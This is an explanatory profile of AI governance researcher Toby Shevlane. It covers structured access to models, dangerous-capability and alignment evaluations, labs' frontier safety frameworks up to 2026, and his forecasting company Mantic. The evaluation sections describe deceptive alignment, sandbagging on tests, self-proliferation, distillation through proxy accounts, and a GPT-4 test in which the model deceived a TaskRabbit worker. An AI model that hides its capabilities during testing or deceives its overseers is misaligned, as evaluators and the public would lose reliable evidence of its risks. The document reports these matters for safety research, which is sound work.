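# Toby Shevlane: structured access, model evaluation and the forecasting company Mantic

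## Sharing AI research: publication norms and structured access

Toby Shevlane researches AI governance, the study of how companies, governments and scientists can steer AI. He wrote his doctorate in Oxford's Faculty of Law while working at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the university. In April 2022 he joined DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, where he spent about two and a half years and was lead author of the 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks". In 2024 he co-founded Mantic, a London company whose AI systems forecast world events.

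Shevlane's early work was on publication norms, the shared expectations about which AI research, code and models researchers should release, and when. AI is unusual because researchers can publish the thing they have made as well as a description of it. A published model consists of code and weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, copy it, or train it further for a purpose its developer never had in mind. A model released this way has open weights, and its developer can't see what people do with it or withdraw the copies they have downloaded.

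OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, tried two ways around this. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that had learned to predict the next word in a large body of internet text and could write passable articles. Fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and fake reviews in bulk, OpenAI published only a small version at first, then released larger ones over the next nine months, a policy it called staged release. In June 2020 it began offering access to GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. Users sent text to OpenAI's servers and got text back, but nobody outside the company except Microsoft, an investor, got the weights. This let OpenAI control what people could do with the model.

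### Does publishing help attackers or defenders?

Both sides in the argument over GPT-2 borrowed ideas from computer security. People who find a software flaw usually warn the vendor, wait a few weeks for a fix, and then publish. They reason that attackers will find the flaw anyway, that defenders can't fix what they don't know about, and that secrecy is poor protection. OpenAI's critics said the same of language models, and OpenAI used the security term "responsible disclosure" when it called its policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether this reasoning holds for AI.

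They list the conditions under which a publication would help one side more than the other. Publishing adds little risk if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out or by sharing it among themselves. The risk also depends on whether attackers read research at all, how much skill and money an attack would still take, and how easily knowledge meant for defence can be used for offence. (A forger, for example, can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.) Publication therefore most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher shares. A new insight matters most to strong groups that were close to finding it themselves, code helps weaker groups, and trained model weights help those who couldn't pay for the training.

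Defenders benefit under the same conditions, plus a few more. Someone has to work on a remedy, a remedy has to be possible, and it has to reach the people who need it at a bearable cost. Software tends to meet these conditions, because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and installs itself over the internet. Other fields meet them less well. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing a centrifuge design in the 1960s would have helped a state build a nuclear bomb but would not have helped anyone build a better shelter.

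On this account, AI is more like the locks than the software. AI systems imitate things that people do, so the weakness they exploit is often a social habit, which can't be patched. Thieves had already used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice. Detection software offers limited help. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that wrote fake news for research purposes, found that the articles left after their detector had filtered a batch were harder to catch, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Screening telephone calls for synthetic voices would mean surveillance and false alarms. The most likely defenders, companies such as Facebook, employ enough AI researchers to make the relevant discoveries themselves, so they gain little from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude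 that publishing AI research will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

The paper's argument is conceptual, without measurements, and its authors call it preliminary. It weighs only how much publishing research helps deliberate misuse against how much it helps protect against misuse. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, so an unfavorable result doesn't by itself mean that research should go unpublished. I think the most contestable step in the argument gets too little discussion.

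Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to take, setting aside the argument, often made by researchers, that holding back is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. This rule makes sense for a field that can act together. Shevlane's doctoral work later examined whether AI research was such a field.

### What happened when labs held back

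In his dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane studied three attempts to let risk influence how researchers share their work: the GPT-2 release, the GPT-3 API, and ethics review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He drew on 42 interviews, conducted between 2019 and 2021, with people in the field.

Staged release could work only if other groups held back too, and they did so unevenly. The Grover team delayed releasing its largest model but published the training code, and it sent the weights to researchers who emailed after doing little more than googling their names. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and meant to release it. OpenAI's head of policy didn't quite persuade him to hold back, but a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, convinced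 him by arguing that GPT-2 was fairly harmless but that the habit of caution was worth starting. Leahy's model also turned out to be weaker than he had thought. Two graduate students at Brown University put a full-size equivalent online in August, Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September, and OpenAI published the last version of GPT-2 in November. An OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that the rival models had contributed to that decision.

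All these groups trained their models on Google's cloud service, which Leahy and the Brown students used for free. Leahy valued his computing time at about $43,000. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that Google had a commercial motive, because research that ran most easily on its chips was good marketing for them.

So the "someone else will publish it" argument, which the 2020 paper had excluded, turned out to be fairly accurate. OpenAI reported in November 2019 that the machine-written disinformation it had feared had not yet appeared on public platforms. This is only weak evidence against the original alarm, because the strongest versions of the model had been hard to get for much of the period.

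GPT-3 was harder to copy than GPT-2. Training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, compared with 2.5 × 10²¹ for GPT-2, and when Shevlane wrote, nobody had released an open equivalent. The NeurIPS conference scheme was the weakest of the three. NeurIPS accepted nearly 2,000 papers in 2020, and its organisers sent 13 for ethical review and rejected four on ethical grounds. They also required authors to add a statement on the work's broader impact, but most of the statements were poor, and the organisers weakened the rule a year later.

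Shevlane found that the people who designed these schemes generally started from what they could already control, such as a release date or the wording of a paper, rather than from the gravest risk, and narrowed their discussion of risk to match. They paid little attention to the slow build-up of methods across thousands of papers because nobody could control it. He concluded that none of the schemes could cope with AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity's existence, because an API restricts access to one model but doesn't stop the methods behind it from spreading. Without much confidence, he sketched an alternative in which companies keep their methods as trade secrets, governments regulate the products, and academics concentrate on understanding AI systems instead of building stronger ones. He had joined DeepMind before he finished revising the text, and declares this as a conflict of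 interest.

### The structured access proposal

Shevlane generalised from the GPT-3 API to structured access, which means letting people use an AI system through a controlled interface instead of giving them a copy. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, named an existing practice. He calls it an "emerging paradigm" and cites examples such as GPT-3 and a Google image service that recognises the faces of certain celebrities, for selected customers only. A related term is "structured transparency", the idea of letting someone learn one thing and nothing else, as a sniffer dog reveals whether a bag holds explosives without exposing the rest of its contents. The chapter was earlier titled "Structured Access to AI Capabilities", and Shevlane's summary for GovAI, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, still uses that title.

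The argument starts from the fact that software is both information and a tool. A model's weights can be read, copied and shared, and on the right computer they can also write an essay or sort documents. A developer who treats the model as information can only decide how much of it to disclose. That works for facts but badly for know-how, because no amount of disclosure allows the good uses while preventing the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive replies. They published the model but left out the last piece of code that users needed to get text from it. Users could then generate nothing unless they found substitute code online, which gave them unrestricted use of the model. Recipients can also pass information on, and the developer can't take it back. Lending out the tool avoids both problems because the developer can limit what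 people do with it and later withdraw access, much as a building's owner can with a keycard.

By this standard, the staged release of GPT-2 was not structured access. The smaller models were worse at nearly everything, including harmless tasks, and users of each version had a copy they could alter.

Under structured access, a developer has to enforce two kinds of restriction. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are technical, such as training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill, or filtering its outputs. Others are procedural. For example, a company that doesn't want its model diagnosing patients can refuse accounts to people who plan to offer diagnoses, instead of removing medicine from the training data. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting round the use controls by retraining the model, removing its safeguards or building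 their own version. These require ordinary cybersecurity and some protection against model stealing, in which someone collects a system's answers in bulk and trains a new model on them. People in the field now usually call this distillation.

Both kinds of control are possible on a user's own machine. Shevlane reviews several methods, including one that makes a network so sensitive to changes in its weights that further training ruins it, and another that encrypts the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. He considers this approach difficult and worthwhile mainly where a cloud service won't do, as in a self-driving car that may lose its connection. Control is much easier on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor requests, cap their number, give different users different rights and close accounts. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into generally safe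 ones (extracting keywords from a passage), forbidden ones (spam) and ones it would judge case by case (social media posts). It could also change these decisions later. That matters because by the time the effects of a technology are clear, it has usually spread too far to withdraw, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge.

In the chapter, Shevlane acknowledges several unsolved problems. Interfaces gave outside researchers too little access for their work. Developers still needed ways to check what users did while respecting their privacy. Many university labs couldn't afford to run such a service. And OpenAI made its own rules without being accountable to anyone outside the company. Shevlane suggests that a shared hub, similar to the code-sharing site GitHub, could host many developers' models and decide who gets access to what, or that governments could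 set the standards.

### Objections

An obvious objection to structured access is that it puts a few companies in charge. Shevlane answers with the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom to act and a power over how others act. Open weights leave every user free to do as they like with a model, but they give nobody a say in common rules and make such rules harder to maintain. He also doubts that wide availability favours the weak. Handcuffs are on open sale but mostly help the police, who have the legal right to use them, and an employee can't use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss. These are good arguments against the claim that open release democratises AI, but they don't show that a company will use its control well. Shevlane's remedy is outside regulation, which structured access needs but can't provide. Open weights also give users the more modest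 power to leave a supplier, which mattered a good deal to businesses by 2026.

Structured access is also hard to police, as several cases in the dissertation show. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, borrowed a doctoral student's access and had GPT-3 write self-help posts, one of which reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped by choice after two weeks. Nothing in the text could have revealed the misuse, because the offence was letting readers think a person had written it. Monitoring caught players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure built on GPT-3, generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's makers for a filter, and players then complained about their privacy and about false alarms over phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". An OpenAI employee also told Shevlane how hard it was to draft terms that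 let a user show GPT-3 to friends but not quiz it about Muhammad on a stage in London. A defender of structured access can reply that open weights allow no monitoring at all, and that a developer can correct its mistakes under an API. That seems right but incomplete, since Shevlane notes that a company has a commercial reason not to ban uses its customers have built businesses on.

Outside researchers have the most concrete complaint. Many of them studied GPT-3 through the API, testing its truthfulness and biases, and early users got better code out of it than OpenAI's own staff had. But Shevlane lists five things they lacked: enough queries, a view of the weights and the network's internal activity, freedom to alter the model beyond fine-tuning (further training on new data), the original training data, and versions saved partway through training. Leahy, by then working with the research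 group Eleuther on models it had trained itself, told him that the second-to-last layer of a network held the richest information about meaning, which nobody could have found out through the API. Without the training data, a researcher can't tell whether an impressive answer is new or copied from the internet.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, studied the problem more systematically by reviewing past studies and interviewing AI researchers. They found that limited access often hinders research and that the access people need varies greatly between research areas. They recommended a dedicated "research API". Shevlane had proposed much the same in his GovAI summary, where he suggested that researchers could send in code for the company to run on the model and get back only the results, and that trusted researchers could have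 special logins with deeper access. This would address much of the complaint, but companies would have to choose to build it or governments would have to make them.

### Structured access in 2026

Structured access works best while the controlled model is hard to match. Shevlane wrote in the dissertation that this window is temporary, because others can start trying to replicate a lab's work as soon as the lab announces it. As of late 2026 the window is short, because the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by some months.

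American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, finds them "already widely used across the American economy" and attributes this to cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier. Its main examples, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. They used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committee adds that much of the use is hard to track, as one would expect when users don't have to log in. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites spending data from the payments company Ramp. Of Ramp's customers that spend money on AI, 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese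 models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, though OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated. Companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines don't need to pay such platforms, so the true share is probably higher.

The two committee chairmen warn that removing these models later would take years and cost billions, as it did with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Shevlane similarly argued that open release is irreversible. But the chairmen worry mostly about dependence on China, and structured access is not meant to prevent uses like Airbnb's customer-service bot. It matters more to his argument that people who intend harm can now get nearly the same capabilities without anyone monitoring their use.

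Distillation is a more direct test of structured access. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* cites an April 2026 White House memo warning that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale through proxy accounts. OpenAI had relied on usage quotas to prevent this, and one of its employees told Shevlane that model stealing would be an issue only with the very largest customers. Many small accounts working together can get around such quotas. The House Homeland Security Committee says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The chairmen are arguing for a position, and the share is hard to establish. But if they are even partly right, the distinction between lending a tool and giving away information is weaker than the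 2022 chapter's argument requires. Shevlane had noticed a mild form of the problem, remarking in a note that an alien who drove a car could learn something about how cars work.

There is little support in the industry for closing off open models. Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the companies that backed an open letter on open source in July 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). OpenAI's API had been Shevlane's leading example of structured access.

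That leaves structured access as a way to delay the spread of the newest models. The value of the delay depends on whether defenders have a remedy to prepare, a question Shevlane and Dafoe raised in 2020. A few months' warning is valuable to people who can patch software, but worth much less against a weapon with no countermeasure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal from October, keeps structured access and ties it to capability. As models grow stronger, fewer people would get access, on stricter terms, up to a ceiling beyond which nobody should run them. Assigning a model to a tier requires a way to find out what it can do, which is the problem Shevlane turned to at DeepMind.

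## Testing models for extreme risks at Google DeepMind

In May 2023, a year after Shevlane joined DeepMind, he and 20 co-authors proposed a way for developers to find out whether an AI model could help cause a disaster. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that nobody chooses a general-purpose model's skills one by one. The model picks them up in training, and some surprise the people who trained it. A company could therefore build a model that is good at hacking or designing weapons without trying to.

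Developers already ran tests, called evaluations, for problems such as racial bias, false statements and the recitation of copyrighted text. Very few of these tests looked for harm on the scale the paper calls extreme, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a war between states. The paper's co-authors included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of DeepMind's main competitors, along with academics and people from policy institutes. The paper proposed a plan and included no original experiments.

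### Two questions about a model

The plan relies on two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm if it, or its user, tried. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a well-behaved model that is very good at hacking is still dangerous if a criminal uses it, and a model that behaves badly can't do much damage if it has few skills.

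Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities and say that the list is incomplete.

| Capability | What a model with it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find flaws in computer systems, write code to exploit them and avoid detection |
| Deception | Tell believable lies, keep track of what to hide and pass as a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Talk people into false beliefs or unethical acts |
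| Political strategy | Plan how someone could gain and use political influence |
| Weapons acquisition | Give usable instructions for making a biological weapon |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans with many dependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or make people who build them much more productive |
| Situational awareness | Tell a test from real use, and know facts about itself and its developer |
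| Self-proliferation | Break out of its developer's computers, earn money and rent machines to run other AI systems |

Some of these capabilities would mostly help a human attacker, while situational awareness matters more if the model itself is working against its overseers. Under political strategy, the paper gives the example of a model that scores highly in forecasting competitions on world affairs. Shevlane's next company, Mantic, set out to build systems that can do this.

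"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims are bad. Good behaviour in testing therefore doesn't lower the danger rating, but the developer has to demonstrate it, along with strong controls against misuse, before releasing such a model. A model can be highly dangerous without having every skill itself, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system can supply the missing ones.

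Alignment evaluations test whether a model pursues long-term goals nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down, or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against people. They also test whether it resists malicious users. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" predicts that these tests will be the hardest to build. A tester can measure hacking ability by setting a hacking task, but good behaviour has to hold in situations that no tester has thought of. If a chatbot says it doesn't mind being switched off, the tester still knows very little about what it would do if it could prevent it.

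"Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggests several partial remedies, none of which was mature in 2023. AI systems could write far more tests than people can. Testers could set honeypots, which are situations designed to draw out misbehavior. Researchers could also study a model's internal activity for signs of its goals, or for cases where its answers contradict information encoded in the network.

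The plan leaves out two other sources of harm. One is a model that does an important job badly, which ordinary accuracy tests can catch. The other is "structural risk", which depends heavily on how AI interacts with politics and the economy. Testing a model in isolation reveals little about structural risk.

### What a worrying result should change

Suppose a developer is about to train a large model and finds that a smaller experimental version is unexpectedly good at cyber-offence. The smaller model can find an unknown flaw in a company's network, write code to exploit it and hide its tracks. Under the plan, this result should affect how the developer trains, releases, guards and tells others about the large model.

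Precautions start with training, because it is safest not to build a dangerous model at all. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends that developers use a small model to predict how a large one will score, and delay the training run if the prediction is bad enough. They can then investigate where the dangerous skill came from, change the training data or methods, or settle for a weaker model. Once training starts, they should repeat the tests at regular intervals and be ready to pause. To make a pause easier, they can, for example, keep other work ready for the idle chips and avoid promising customers a release date.

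If the developer goes ahead and the finished model is still skilled at hacking, it has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends a gradual release, in which more people get access as evidence of safety builds up. The developer should keep monitoring the model after release, because users find new tricks, and should repeat the tests before giving it new tools or substantial further training. It must also be able to withdraw the model, which is possible under structured access but not with open weights. Use inside the company also carries risks, since a model that the lab's own engineers use as a coding assistant could slip subtle flaws into their code.

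The developer should also warn other labs and regulators, and let auditors or outside researchers criticise its risk assessment before release. Warning other labs could backfire, because rivals might infer from a detailed report of a hacking result that a strong product is coming and rush out their own. The paper suggests that labs tell each other promptly about alignment problems but report a dangerous capability only when it passes some high threshold, and withhold the details until release.

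A model that can break into networks is worth stealing and might also attack the systems it runs on, so the developer has to guard against its own staff, outside thieves and the model itself. Security requires isolated machines, tight limits on internet access, two people's approval for any change to the system, and a quick way to cut the model off.

Shevlane and colleagues want three groups to run the tests. The developer's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Outside researchers would probably work through an API, with the drawbacks that early GPT-3 users had complained about. Independent auditors would judge whether the model is safe to release, though hardly any existed in 2023.

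The plan is weakest on how test results should affect decisions. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" says that "sufficiently concerning" results should delay training, but it doesn't say how good at hacking a model has to be before a lab must stop. It asks governments to require outside audits and to write these tests into regulation. Until governments do so, a company chooses the tests, grades the results, and decides whether to act on a result that could cost it a great deal of money.

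### What the tests can miss

Dangerous capability evaluations are better at showing that a model has a skill than at ruling it out. A model that breaks into a test network can break into networks like that one, but a model that fails may have been prompted in the wrong way. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. Testers therefore have to try better prompts, extra training and software tools to draw out a skill, and even then they can't be sure that a determined user won't do better.

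Shevlane and colleagues name several more gaps. Some skills appear only in larger models, which undermines the plan's reliance on small ones for early warning. Testers can't foresee every route to disaster, especially those a very capable model might invent. A model may become more dangerous after testing because someone connects it to a newer one. A model with enough situational awareness could also recognise a test and behave well until it was over, which the field calls deceptive alignment. Shevlane and colleagues call evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and they worry that people will trust a pass too much and release a risky model believing it is safe.

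Testing can also be dangerous. An attacker may learn from the results what is possible, and the test questions and prompting tricks can help someone build or unlock a dangerous model. Shevlane and Dafoe had described this dilemma about publication in 2020, and it applies to safety research too. A test can also do direct harm. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had GPT-4 write deceptive messages that went to a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit. In the extreme case, a careless test of whether a model can spread itself across the internet could let it do so.

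Tests can become less reliable when developers use them to decide which models to keep. If developers train a model to pass a test, passing is no longer good evidence that the model is safe, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but not on the road. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" recommends keeping some tests secret. But it acknowledges that even a lab that never trains on the tests, and only discards models that fail them, may over the years favour training methods that produce models good at looking safe.

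### From proposal to company policy

A few tests of this kind predated the plan. The Alignment Research Center had checked GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release, and OpenAI had looked at whether GPT-4 could help with hacking or buy certain chemicals. At DeepMind, Mary Phuong was leading a project that included a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

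Phuong, Shevlane and colleagues followed this up in March 2024 with *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which they piloted new tests on Google's Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings). The team found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is now useful mainly for its methods.

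In its 2024 update on responsible AI, Google wrote that it was using a 2023 DeepMind paper, on an early warning system for new risks from general-purpose models, to inform its decisions about training, deployment and security. Google didn't give the paper's title, but the description closely matches *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Other companies' policies also resemble the paper's plan, but they may not have come from it, since people at several labs were working on the same ideas.

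The biggest addition since 2023 is a set of thresholds that Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls Critical Capability Levels. To set them, Google's staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. Google also uses a lower alert threshold as a warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber-offence but not the critical level, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, and Google kept its protective measures in place. Google has since added Tracked Capability Levels alongside the critical ones.

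Google announced a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, in September 2026. The next month, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google published its assessments in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report covers loss of control over the model and three areas of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Outside testers helped assess all three areas of misuse. Google also examined whether the model could recognise when it was being tested on weapons and underperform on purpose. The alignment part of the report deals with cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task but not its purpose. Google therefore asks both questions in the 2023 plan, whether a model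 could do serious harm and whether it would.

The release also resembled the gradual release in the plan. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that cybersecurity defenders got the model first, which gave them a head start on patching flaws.

Disclosure has been less consistent. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, found that Google did not publish a key safety document for the model until weeks after its release, and an AI governance expert called the document "meager". Some developers had less to disclose. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), lists more than ten chemical and biological evaluations by Anthropic for Claude 4 Opus and none for R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

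### Biology thresholds and the problem of a sudden jump

Biological weapons are the hardest risk to set a threshold for, because nobody can run the decisive experiment. Companies rely on substitutes, many of them quizzes that a computer can mark. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that such quizzes make up about 40% of Anthropic's published biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models soon answer nearly every question correctly, and it is unclear what a high score implies about the risk of a real weapon. Epoch AI concludes that the evaluations show little more than that the danger is plausible.

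Companies have responded by taking precautions before they are sure a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* explains that the company released the agent with the precautions for its "High" biology threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This is a sensible response to lopsided evidence, but it means that the threshold marks the point where a company can no longer rule out a danger, which may come well before the model is actually dangerous.

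Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. The company released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used on its Fable models.

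The same document shows cyber results affecting a release, much as in the 2023 plan. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation that Anthropic reports. In agent tests without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Anthropic found no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack, but temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) while it works to reduce false alarms.

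In November Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. The public gets Claude Fable 5.2, which has strict biology and cyber safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents at length, agrees with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubts the method behind it. He quotes the results of an exercise in which teams of experts worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second thought they could not have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams'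 work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

Mowshowitz expects that at some point a model will overcome these failings all at once, and he isn't convinced the exercise would give warning. Anthropic accepts part of this worry. Its *Risk Report* (2026) says its assessment of misalignment risk is limited partly because capabilities might change suddenly with scale and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Shevlane and colleagues had named both problems in 2023.

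His more practical complaint is that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed the threshold. The graders' estimate nearly doubled in under two months, and an outsider can't tell whether 30 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough. The low feasibility scores are a decent reason to think that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but a poor guide to how far below, which a developer needs to know before training the next model.

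A numerical threshold would help, but people could still disagree about it. For AI research, Anthropic watches for signs including a sustained doubling, because of AI, in the pace of its own development. In September it reported that it had found no such doubling in its internal measures. Mowshowitz cites a November estimate by METR, the independent evaluator that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's testing team, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have declared that it had crossed its threshold for automated research.

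## Mantic: how its forecasting system works

Shevlane founded Mantic in 2024 with Ben Day, who has a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge. The company revealed its plans in August 2025, when it announced $4 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Episode 1, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth*. It offered businesses and governments forecasts of events such as supply-chain disruptions and geopolitical shocks. One sample question, in UKTN's *AI startup that ‘predicts’ world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025), was whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz.

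In a short biography in Founder Lodge's company listing *Mantic*, Shevlane gives his research on model evaluation, safety and governance as his previous job and doesn't mention any change in his views on AI risk. Mantic's stated aim is to improve decisions in business and government by making good forecasts available in very large numbers. In November 2025 Shevlane told Robert de Neufville, who writes the newsletter *Telling the Future*, that within a few months it would no longer be clear that systems like Mantic's were worse than human professionals.

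Mantic works on judgmental forecasting, which means using research and reasoning to estimate the probability of events when there is too little data for a statistical model. A statistician can predict tomorrow's electricity demand from years of daily readings, but no such record exists for whether a particular ceasefire will hold. The book *Superforecasting* made the practice popular, and people now use the word "superforecaster" for anyone with an exceptional record at it. At its launch, Mantic argued that purely data-driven methods had failed to predict human affairs because the task requires both research and flexible reasoning.

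### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster's accuracy can only be judged over many questions, because an event given an 80% chance may not happen even if the forecast was sound. The score also has to give forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. A proper scoring rule does this by making that probability the one with the best expected score.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus, the forecasting site where Mantic competes, converts it into a baseline score that is easier to read. On a yes-or-no question the formula is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and giving the actual outcome a probability of 100% scores 100. A forecast of 80% scores about 68 if the event happens and about −132 if it doesn't.

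Suppose the true chance of the event is 80%. Someone who says 80% will average about 28 points on questions like this. Someone who exaggerates to 95% will score almost 93 when the event happens but lose 332 when it doesn't, for an average of about 8. Someone who cautiously says 60% will average about 15. The honest forecast has the best average, but the exaggerator will score higher than the honest forecaster on four questions in five, which causes problems when the score is used to train a model.

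The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes extreme mistakes less severely. If an event happens, a 10% forecast scores 0.81 and a 1% forecast scores 0.98, which is not much worse. On the baseline scale, the same forecasts score −232 and −564.

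### From research to a probability

Mantic described its system in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, which Thinking Machines Lab published in March 2026. Thinking Machines, an AI company, sells Tinker, the training service Mantic uses, so both companies had a commercial interest in good results. The system worked in two stages, research and then prediction, a design Mantic traces to academic papers from 2022 and 2024.

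In the research stage, AI agents look for evidence relevant to the question. For example, if the question were whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, they would search for news of a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and information about the state of the Venezuelan economy. The system then condenses what they find into a prompt for a language model.

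In the prediction stage, when a question asks whether something will happen by a certain date, the language model uses a mixture model to describe when the event might happen. It picks several scenarios, gives each a curve showing how the chance of the event builds up over time, and weights the scenarios by how plausible they are. Adding up the weighted curves gives a probability for any deadline.

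As a hypothetical example, suppose the question is whether two governments will sign a trade agreement within 90 days. The model puts 30% on a fast scenario, in which the talks are nearly finished and the average wait is 60 days, and 70% on a slow one, in which they have stalled and the average wait is 1,000 days. The simplest curve is the exponential, which assumes the chance of a signing on any given day stays the same until it happens. With an average wait of m days, the probability of a signing within t days is 1 − e^(−t/m). For 90 days, that is 78% in the fast scenario and 9% in the slow one, and the weighted total is 0.3 × 0.777 + 0.7 × 0.086, or about 29%.

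| Deadline | Fast scenario | Slow scenario | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 3% | 14% |
| 90 days | 78% | 9% | 29% |
| 365 days | Almost 100% | 31% | 51% |

This method keeps the answers consistent, since a later deadline can never get a lower probability than an earlier one. It also makes the model account for how soon the event could happen, not just whether it will. But the result still depends on judgment. If the model had put 40% on the fast scenario instead of 30%, the 90-day forecast would have been 36%.

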